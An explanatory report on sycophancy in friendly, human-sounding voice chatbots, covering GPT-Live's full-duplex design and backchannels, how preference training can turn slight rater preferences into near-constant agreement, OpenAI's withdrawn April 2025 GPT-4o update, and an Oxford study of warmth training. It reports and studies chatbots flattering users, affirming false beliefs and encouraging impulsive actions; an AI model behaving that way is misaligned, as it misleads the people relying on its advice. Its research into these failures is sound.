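# Sycophancy and the warm, human-sounding voice of AI chatbots: effects on users' trust and judgement

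## What warm, agreeable voice chatbots are and how they work

A voice chatbot is a program that holds spoken conversations with people. It uses a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Most voice chatbots are friendly, encouraging and sympathetic, and the newest ones pause, laugh and murmur while the user is still speaking. Language models also tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The worry is that listeners may believe a pleasant, human-sounding voice more readily than they should, especially when it agrees with them. But a chatbot can sound human, use friendly words or agree with the user without doing the other two.

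Suppose a driver tells a chatbot on their phone, "I'm lending my cousin my whole emergency fund for his food truck. He's signed a note, so I can't lose it." The last claim is false, because a signed promise to repay is worth little if the truck fails and the cousin has no money. The plan is also doubtful, though reasonable people could disagree about how doubtful. The chatbot might answer in any of four ways.

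| | Cool | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrects** | "You can lose it. If the truck fails, he may have nothing to repay you with. Keep the emergency fund." | "It's kind of you to back him. I'd worry, though: if the truck fails, he may have nothing to repay you with, note or no note. Could you lend him less?" |
| **Agrees** | "Correct. The note secures the money. Go ahead." | "Oh, I love this! He's lucky to have you, and with a signed note you're completely covered. Go for it!" |

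The columns differ in warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy in wording or tone. The rows differ in sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts or merits warrant. Both replies in the bottom row are sycophantic, including the one that isn't warm.

Sycophancy can concern facts or the user's conduct and plans. The two agreeing replies do both, since they confirm a false belief about the note and approve the loan. A chatbot could also get the fact right and still flatter the plan ("You may never see it again, but what a generous thing to do!"). Factual sycophancy is easier to measure because a researcher can check the reply against a known answer. For a plan, the researcher needs another standard, such as what a range of people with no stake in the matter would advise. Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy. If the driver had proposed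 lending a small sum they could easily spare, "sounds reasonable" would be a fair answer.

Speech also has prosody, which is its pitch, rhythm, stress and pace. A printed table cannot show whether "you can lose it" is said gently or curtly. The four replies establish only that language can express warmth and sycophancy separately. In practice, training a model to be friendlier might well make it more agreeable too.

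### When more trust is a mistake

Trust here means the user's stated confidence in the chatbot's ability or good intentions, which researchers can measure with a questionnaire. Reliance means acting on the chatbot's advice, and researchers measure it by what people do. The two can differ. The driver may tell a researcher that they don't much trust chatbots and still transfer the money that evening. Overreliance means following the advice when it is wrong.

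More trust is not in itself a harm. Say a chatbot is right on a share *a* of questions, the user alone would be right on a share *b* of the same questions, and the user follows the chatbot at a rate *r*, without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The user then ends up right on a share

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

of questions, and a higher *r* helps whenever *a* is larger than *b*. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and a user who is right 70% of the time, raising *r* from 50% to 80% takes the user from 80 correct decisions in a hundred to 86. Overreliance rises over the same stretch, from 5 cases in a hundred to 8, even though the user is better off. Now put the chatbot's accuracy at 60%. The same rise in reliance takes the user from 65 correct decisions down to 62. So a finding that a pleasant voice makes people trust a chatbot more, or follow it more, says little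 about harm until someone sets it beside how often the chatbot is right. Trust becomes a distortion when it outruns accuracy.

That gap can arise in two ways. A lifelike voice or a friendly manner might raise trust without changing the quality of the answers. Sycophancy makes the chatbot's agreement less informative while the user continues to take it at face value. For example, if an adviser endorses 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, a user who thinks their own plan has an even chance of being good should raise that to 75% after an endorsement. If the adviser endorses 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, the user should raise it only to about 51%. A user who still raises it to 75% has made a serious mistake without trusting the adviser any more than before, so a questionnaire about trust would not catch it.

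### Three generations of voice system

A voice chatbot's design affects how much of the user's manner of speaking reaches it and how lifelike it sounds in reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT has gone through three designs.

The original voice mode chained three models together. The first transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read that reply aloud. The language model received only the transcript, so the user's intonation and rhythm were lost. A driver who says "I can't lose it" with a nervous laugh and one who says it flatly produce much the same text. The text-to-speech model likewise set its tone from the written reply alone. Replies were also delayed because each model had to wait for the one before it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls the resulting speech "slow and stilted".

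Advanced Voice Mode, the next design, used one model to hear, compose and speak, working directly on sound. This kept details that transcription had discarded and shortened the delay, as OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026). The model could not decide when to speak. It began its reply only when a small separate program, the turn detector, judged that the user had finished. The system interrupted the user if the detector guessed too soon, and the conversation dragged if it guessed too late. Because the detector relied on silence, a pause for thought or background noise could mislead it. The model also had to stay quiet until the user stopped, so it could not murmur encouragement while the user was speaking.

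The software developer Simon Willison also noted in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that ChatGPT's voice mode had stayed on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026, when OpenAI's frontier model was GPT-5.5. For some time, then, the most lifelike way of using ChatGPT was also one of the less accurate. That combination is the most likely to lead users to trust a chatbot more than its accuracy justifies.

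GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on July 8, 2026, is a full-duplex voice model, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares it to a telephone call and older systems to a walkie-talkie. Unlike those systems, GPT-Live has no turn detector in its audio path. Sound flows in and out continuously, and many times a second the model chooses whether to talk, listen, wait, interrupt, make a listening noise, or call a tool such as web search. Like Advanced Voice Mode, it works on sound directly, but it also has control over timing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety testing, it can follow pauses, interruptions and changes of pace. The language-tutoring company Speak found that GPT-Live interrupted its learners almost 80% less than turn-based systems had,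 according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

Other full-duplex models came before OpenAI's GPT-Live. The research lab Kyutai released one called Moshi in 2024, and the chipmaker Nvidia built on it in January 2026. GPT-Live brought the design to a mass audience.

### One model talks, another works out the answer

When a request needs a web search, deeper reasoning or several steps of work, GPT-Live's voice model passes it to a second model and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. At launch, the second model was GPT-5.5. According to Uberti and Malkani, the system opens a session with this background model as soon as the call begins and loads the conversation into it, so that the model is ready to answer later requests.

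GPT-Live is much more accurate than Advanced Voice Mode. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-Live scored 84.2% at its highest reasoning setting, while Advanced Voice Mode scored 45.3%, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. People who trust ChatGPT's voice more than they did in June 2026 may therefore have good reason to.

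Because two models share the work, it is harder to tell which one produced an agreeable reply. GPT-5.5 probably looks up the failure rate of food trucks if the driver asks for it, but the voice model may reply by itself if the driver only mentions the loan in passing. OpenAI rates the voice model as less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, the version that reasons at length, and says that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. A typed test of the background model may therefore not predict what a user will hear in a casual conversation.

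Listeners also can't tell from the voice how much reasoning went into an answer, since both quick and longer reasoning can sound fluent. People on the free plan get a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, which can call only the quick "Instant" form of GPT-5.5, while paying users can ask for longer reasoning.

Outside companies that build on GPT-Live have even more control. OpenAI says that since September 2026 they have been able to set the voice's tone, pace and conversational style through written instructions, and to choose the background model separately, including one from another company. A company could pair a gushing voice with a background model that gives blunt advice, or a flat voice with one that flatters. These two settings correspond only roughly to the columns and rows of the food-truck table, because the voice model still puts the background model's findings into speech and answers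 small talk itself.

### Does "mhmm" mean "I'm listening" or "I agree"?

A backchannel is a short sound or word, such as "mhmm", that a listener makes while the other person speaks. OpenAI says GPT-Live uses backchannels "so you know it's following along". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a practical reason for them in an interview with the journalist Joanna Stern, saying that people lose their train of thought without such sounds from the AI. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported the remark in *OpenAI总裁放出狠话* (2026).

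But people use the same sounds for other purposes. OpenAI's examples include "mhmm", "yeah" and "got it". "Got it" expresses only understanding, but "yeah" is also the everyday English word for agreeing. Timing affects how a sound is understood too. A murmur halfway through "I'm lending my cousin..." comes before there is a claim to agree with, but a "yeah" straight after "so I can't lose it" follows a complete, false claim, and the driver could easily hear it as confirmation.

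If the driver does hear the sound as agreement, that agreement isn't based on an assessment of the whole plan, because the voice model makes the sound before the driver has finished describing it, and quite possibly before the background model has done any work on it. A careful correction may follow ten seconds later, after three or four encouraging noises. An experiment could test whether the correction undoes the impression those noises left, by playing people the same conversation with and without the backchannels and asking what they think the chatbot's opinion is.

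OpenAI's published tests measure how well a model manages a conversation, not what listeners take its sounds to mean. GPT-Live-1 beat the company's earlier speech model for developers, GPT-Realtime-2.1, by 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench, which covers pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels.

Written records will not help much either. ChatGPT's display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still need conversations as separate messages, so software divides the speech into turns afterwards. Uberti and Malkani write that a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant while the user is talking should not necessarily become a separate message. A researcher checking transcripts for sycophancy may therefore never see these murmurs. For now, it seems best to count "mhmm" as part of how a chatbot sounds and leave open how to classify "yeah".

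### How many people use it

When GPT-Live came out, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people talked to ChatGPT each week. That figure covers "features like Voice and Dictation", and dictation only turns a user's spoken message into text, so ChatGPT may not reply aloud. By November the combined figure had reached 250 million, out of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, gave both numbers in an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). About one in five ChatGPT users therefore speaks to it in some form each week, but the totals do not show how many of them hold a spoken conversation, or for how long.

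OpenAI said in November 2026 that virtually all ChatGPT voice users were on GPT-Live, the full-duplex system, and that voice use had nearly doubled since July, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026). The older Standard and Advanced Voice modes leave ChatGPT's settings on December 11, although live video and screen sharing will depend on Advanced Voice for a while longer. Plus and Pro subscribers have had an updated version, GPT-Live-1.1, since October 15, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). Any experiment on ChatGPT's voice from before July 2026 therefore tested a design that most voice users no longer hear.

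### From training to decisions

A chatbot's manner can affect a user's judgement through several steps, each depending on the one before. Training shapes what the chatbot says and how it sounds, partly through preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters or users prefer. What the chatbot says and how it sounds then shape how users see it. They may come to think of it as competent or kind, or they may attribute human qualities such as feelings or intentions to it, which is called anthropomorphism. That impression affects what they believe, and the belief affects what they do, such as whether they transfer money.

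OpenAI had people hold matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live-1 and the older Advanced Voice Mode, and they preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the new system is nicer to talk to, but it does not show that the raters felt they were talking to a person, or that they would have taken its advice about a loan. A listener can find a voice uncannily human and still check its advice with a bank.

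Agreement can also bypass this chain and mislead users even when voice and warmth have no effect. A driver who hears "the note secures the money" in a completely flat voice may believe it simply because it sounds like information, without any sense that a person is speaking. Speech may also mislead in its own way, because the words are gone once spoken and a driver cannot scroll back to check them.

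This makes ordinary product launches poor experiments. GPT-Live changed the voice, the timing and the accuracy of the answers on the same day, so any of these could explain a later rise in trust. To separate the causes, researchers have to vary one thing at a time. They can give people the same words in two different voices, give the same advice in friendlier and cooler wording, or keep voice and friendliness constant and change only whether the chatbot agrees. They also have to record what people decide, as well as ask how they feel about the chatbot.

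## Why developers make chatbots personable and agreeable

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be friendly without flattering people. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and includes a rule against sycophancy. This combination matches the warm correction in the food-truck table. In April 2025, OpenAI nonetheless released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, then had to withdraw it within days. Researchers most often blame such failures on preference training.

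### How preference training works

A chatbot's training has three main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to users' messages. Preference training then pushes it towards the answers that people like best. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure.

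The model writes two answers to the same message, and a human rater picks one. From many such choices the developer trains a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The developer fits the scores so that they predict what raters will choose, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A scores *rA* and answer B scores *rB*, the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*rA* − *rB*)))

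The chance that the rater picks answer A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and increases as A's score rises further above the other answer's.

Next, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores. The reward model is reliable only on answers like the ones it learned from, so the developer also applies a penalty, of strength *b*, when the chatbot strays from how it answered before this stage. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(*r*/*b*), where *r* is the gap between their scores. When *b* is small, even a small gap changes the odds greatly. Rafailov and colleagues also devised a shortcut, DPO, that aims for the same result without a separate reward model.

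### How 60% becomes 98%

After fine-tuning, the model might be equally likely to agree with the driver who thinks a signed note makes the food-truck loan safe or to correct them. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the formula gives a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With *b* = 0.1, the default Rafailov and colleagues use, training multiplies the model's even odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the model then agrees about 98% of the time.

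A few lines of algebra confirm this. Let *p* be the share of agreeable answers after training, and count the correction's score as zero, so that the average reward is *pr*. The penalty is *b* times

*p* ln(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) ln(2(1 − *p*)),

which is zero at an even split and grows as *p* moves away from it. Reward minus penalty peaks where *r* = *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and that means odds of exp(*r*/*b*).

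Although 40% of raters wanted the correction, the driver gets it only 2% of the time, because training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher and does not preserve the raters' disagreement. This is often what a developer wants. If 60% of raters pick the true answer to a factual question, nobody benefits from a chatbot that gives the false one to 40% of users. But when raters slightly prefer agreement, the same process produces a model that agrees almost every time.

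The result depends heavily on *b* and on how often the model agreed with the driver before training. With *b* = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising text, the model would agree only 69% of the time. If it had agreed 1% of the time at the start, training at *b* = 0.1 would raise that to 37%, so a model that is nearly certain of its facts has some protection.

The example also treats the two answers as identical except for agreement, though raters reward accuracy, clarity and other qualities too. It has a single reward signal, while developers often combine several. It assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' tastes exactly and that training reaches the best possible score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes these last two assumptions in a more general analysis and cautions that real systems, with limited data and computing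 power, may behave differently. It finds that light preference training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough to cause the increase.

### What raters and reward models prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that raters favour agreement. It found sycophancy in five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and looked for a cause in the kind of data used to train them. The team sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from a published Anthropic dataset that recorded which answer in each pair people preferred. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was friendlier and which better matched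 the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced the raters' choices.

No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest, and truthfulness also helped. Small preferences can still produce large shifts. If raters prefer agreement 56% of the time, an even choice becomes 92% agreement in the calculation above, with *b* = 0.1.

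Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because a bare correction was a line such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", while the sycophantic answer was a paragraph of plausible argument, selected as the best of 4,096 attempts. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, although on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also did worse as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up and were judging a stranger's belief, so their mistakes probably came more often from being misled than from being flattered.

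More recent measurements are also mixed. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On the rest, training a model to earn higher scores should make it more willing to correct people. To check this, the researchers had a reward model pick the best of several replies. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing had scored higher and fell on the others.

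The reward model is also trained only on which answer a rater chose, not on the reason. Someone who prefers "Oh, I love this!" to "You can lose it" may be choosing the friendliness, the agreement or both. If friendly answers in the data also tend to agree with the user, training for either trait will produce some of the other. A developer who wants a chatbot to correct users warmly needs raters to compare warm corrections directly with warm agreement.

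### Sycophancy before preference training

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that preference training is blamed for more sycophancy than it causes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose makers release a copy from each stage of training. They tested every copy for sycophancy on factual questions, opinions and advice on personal problems. Across the nine comparisons, three for each model, the copy from just before preference training had a sycophancy score at least 92% as high as the copy from just after. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

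On the advice test, for example, OLMo 3 scored 53% after pre-training, 84% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference training. Tülu 3 went from 48% to 75% and then to 74%. If the worked example described these models, both would have finished close to 100%. The preferred answers in all three models' data leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, so the raters did favour agreement, but other factors evidently weakened the effect.

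Yang and colleagues also looked for the training examples that most strongly activated a pattern associated with sycophancy inside each model. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning. They tended to be subjective, with cheerful words such as "glad", "pleased" and "fun", while drier, more factual datasets scored lowest. This suggests that friendly writing and agreement may go together in the data, although a high score doesn't prove that an example makes a model sycophantic.

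A large caveat is that much of the fine-tuning data for these models consists of answers written by bigger commercial models, which had already been through preference training. Training on those answers could pass on a tendency to agree that came from the commercial models' raters. The three models are also tiny by commercial standards.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent after pre-training alone but present in every version that had been through later training. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, often saw models that had only been pre-trained abandon correct answers. Models at that stage are bad at holding a conversation and often produce malformed replies, so both results are hard to interpret.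 Yao and colleagues' finding also doesn't show that preference training in particular is responsible, because the later training included supervised fine-tuning.

Developers choose the examples for supervised fine-tuning themselves, which affects who is responsible for a chatbot's agreeableness. If the agreeableness came only from raters' choices, a developer could say that it had given people what they asked for.

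### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows how user feedback can go wrong in a product. The company described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short note from the week of the withdrawal, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account dated May 2, 2025.

The update was meant to improve ChatGPT's default personality and make it feel "more intuitive and effective". It combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, adjustments to memory and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

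OpenAI trains with several reward signals at once, and it believes that the changes together weakened its main one, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An example with invented numbers shows how easily that can happen. The main signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score agreement 0.5 higher than a correction. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the correction scores 0.14 higher overall, and with *b* = 0.1 a model that began evenly split corrects the user 80% of the time. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, agreement scores 0.02 higher, and the model corrects the user only 45% of the time. This happens even though the signal that favours correction still has most of the weight and nobody has decided that the chatbot should flatter people.

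Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from the choices of hired raters. A hired rater reads about a stranger's food truck, while a user's rating comes from the truck's driver, who already believes in the loan. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message also judges the answer, partly because that person may share the mistake. The driver also rates the answer within seconds or minutes, long before the truck has succeeded or failed. In its first account of the failure, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

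Before releasing the ChatGPT model, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, had staff test it by hand, and tried it with a small number of users. The automated evaluations of its behaviour generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off.

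OpenAI then chose to rely on the good numbers from its user trial despite a vague unease about the model. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

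OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and let some users try models early. It also planned to offer a choice of personalities because it believed one default could not suit everyone. This choice could let users decide how warm their chatbot is, but a user who picks the most encouraging personality has not asked for false information.

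These accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI did, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing decision. They are weaker evidence of the causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account includes a test in which the company retrained the model without the thumbs signal, or a figure for how much weight that signal had.

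### What a pleasantness test rewards

Fourteen months later, OpenAI again relied partly on what people enjoyed, building new human evaluations for GPT-Live "to measure pleasantness and the flow of conversation". GPT-Live-1 won about three in four comparisons with Advanced Voice Mode, in which people also judged turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and how natural each conversation felt.

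Many of the qualities such a test rewards are useful. People dislike chatbots that talk over them, and a system that waits through a pause is better at conversation. OpenAI measured accuracy separately, using tests with known answers, so it didn't treat pleasantness as a measure of accuracy.

An agreeable model is pleasant to talk to for ten minutes, and a conversation that short gives a rater little chance to find out that its advice was bad. The comparison could therefore favour a model that agrees too readily. That depends on what people talked about, which OpenAI doesn't describe in the launch announcement. If they planned a dinner, sycophancy would hardly have come up. A fairer check would have some callers assert something false and would record both whether the model corrected them and how much they enjoyed the call. OpenAI also doesn't say in the announcement whether it used the raters'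 choices in training, which would matter more than using them to compare finished models.

The launch announcement lists other areas of safety testing, including self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on AI, but it doesn't list sycophancy. OpenAI says it will monitor emotional reliance after release. Testing for psychosis and mania would presumably catch some sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's delusion, but not bad advice about a loan.

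### Who gains from a likeable chatbot

Developers have a commercial interest in making chatbots that people enjoy. Yang and colleagues note that companies tend to benefit when sycophancy increases engagement, while users bear most of the risk. The usage patterns in OpenAI's trials create a similar incentive, since a model that people use more will look better to those deciding whether to release it.

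This doesn't show that OpenAI set out to flatter its users for profit. It withdrew the April 2025 update within days, even though doing so somewhat damaged its reputation. But that update was so fawning that it caused a scandal. A milder version that users enjoyed would have drawn no complaints, and OpenAI would have had a commercial incentive to keep it even though it was against users' interests.

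The incentive also depends on who is paying. OpenAI charges outside companies $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live's voice layer, so a restaurant using it wants its phone agent to take the booking and end the call. A companion app that sells subscriptions, however, may want people to keep talking.

Users also want likeable chatbots. In experiments they often prefer answers that agree with them, and some have protested when a company retired a voice they were fond of. Yet according to research that Yang and colleagues cite, people demand truthfulness from AI more often than anything else. The same person can have both preferences. The driver may sincerely say they want honest advice and still click thumbs-up on "you're completely covered".

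Friendly, natural speech also has benefits. A kind manner may comfort someone who is frightened or alone. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT's voice for hands-free help, language practice, bedtime stories and chatting on the way to work. Speech also lets people who cannot type or read a screen use a chatbot, and a system that tolerates long pauses is easier for anyone who speaks slowly or struggles in a second language. Yelp, which uses GPT-Live-1 to answer calls for restaurants, told OpenAI that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences.

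None of these benefits requires the chatbot to agree with a false claim. A language learner needs patience but also correction. A frightened person may want sympathy, but agreeing with a groundless fear can make it worse. The case for a warm voice is therefore much stronger than any case for sycophancy, and a developer who could remove the sycophancy and keep the warmth would take away little that benefits users.

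### Developers' rules on flattery

In their public statements, developers oppose sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its February 2025 Model Spec that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and "may politely push back", which permits a correction but doesn't require one. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Google DeepMind advertised "reduced sycophancy" when it released Gemini 3.

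*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. But a rule has little effect until someone tests whether the model follows it. OpenAI had already published its rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but its release process had no test that would have caught that the update broke this rule.

The rule also has limited authority. In the Model Spec version dated April 11, 2025, two weeks before that update, OpenAI ranks every instruction, and higher-ranking instructions override lower ones. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February version, lists "Don't be sycophantic" as a user-level rule. Instructions from a company that builds on the model rank higher, so the company could tell the model to be lavish with praise, and the rule alone would not prevent it.

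## Tests of models: what warmth training does to accuracy and agreement

OpenAI's rules ask for a chatbot that is warm and doesn't flatter. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether those two aims conflict. They retrained five language models to write in a friendlier style, asked each model the same questions before and after, and counted the wrong answers. The study involved no users, so it can show that a model gives worse answers but not whether people would believe them.

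### Retraining five models to sound warmer

The team started from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They sampled equally from six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, requests for advice, creative writing and refusals, so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm about only one subject. The sample contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its meaning and factual accuracy, and compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

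The researchers trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warmer replies using supervised fine-tuning, without preference training. They tracked warmth with GPT-2, a small older model, by estimating how much more likely a reply was to follow words like "My friend said" than words like "The stranger said". Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions saved after the second pass. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer than those of the original models.

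The researchers included "validating language" in their idea of warmth, along with empathy, informal language and words such as "we". Validating language comes close to sycophancy, so the training may have directly taught the models to agree slightly more, even where a rewritten reply kept all its facts.

### How many more answers were wrong

The models answered questions from four standard tests in free text, as a chatbot would. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marking against human judgements.

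| Test | What it covers | Questions | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

These figures are for plain questions. The team also wrote eight versions of each question with an added sentence in which the user expressed happiness, sadness or anger, described their relationship with the chatbot, or said how much was at stake. They wrote all nine versions, including the plain one, with and without a false belief. The full analysis covers 439,792 graded responses.

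The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The simple average of the four rises is 6.8 points. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate the effect at 7.43 points, using a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tests and between models. They also report an average relative increase of 60.3%, which is large partly because the original models made few errors on some tests. A rise from 4% to 9%, for instance, more than doubles the number of errors.

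A web page of the same title by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example of such a mistake. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models say the idea is a hoax, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" and said how fascinating it was.

### Where "10 to 30 percentage points" comes from

According to the article's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. None of the four averages in the table reaches 10, so on each test at least one of the five models must have lost less than 10 points. The range can therefore describe only some combinations of model, test and added sentence, presumably the worst affected. For a plain question, 7.43 points is the better summary. The damage also seems to have varied greatly between models. In the article's chart of losses under each kind of added sentence, the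 scale is marked to 25 points for Qwen-32b but only to 6 for GPT-4o.

In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which is yet another quantity. If a model gets 80% of answers right and its error rate then rises by 7.43 percentage points, it now gets about 73% right. That is 9% fewer correct answers, or 37% more wrong ones.

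### False beliefs and sadness

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a user's wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model made more mistakes with the wrong answer added, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, according to the article. The two figures are consistent if the original models answered about 27% of these questions incorrectly and the warm models about 38%.

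The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user had stated no belief, so most of that 11-point gap was a general loss of accuracy. Adding the user's belief widened the gap by only about 4 points, which reflects a greater willingness to agree. The two effects can't be fully separated, since a question about coughing and heart attacks hints at a misconception even if the user doesn't endorse it.

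Of the sentences added to users' messages, those expressing sadness had the largest effect. When the user said something like "I'm feeling down about everything lately" without stating a false belief, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When users expressed sadness, anger or happiness along with a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points.

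An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap. It compared the same 11.9 points with a baseline of 6.8, whereas the Nature article uses 7.43 and reports a 60% increase. With either baseline, the warm models did worst with unhappy users. A driver who mentions feeling low before asking whether the signed note makes the loan safe would be one such user.

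### Four checks on other explanations

Retraining a model can have side effects that have nothing to do with warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further experiments.

To check for general damage, they gave the models standard tests of broad knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (GSM8K). The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training hadn't removed their safeguards. These results make it unlikely that the larger models had simply become less capable. A developer who ran only these tests before a release would have missed the problem.

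Reply length explained little of the effect of warmth training on errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, which left less room for a correct explanation. But each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character difference accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the team still found an effect of 6.99 points.

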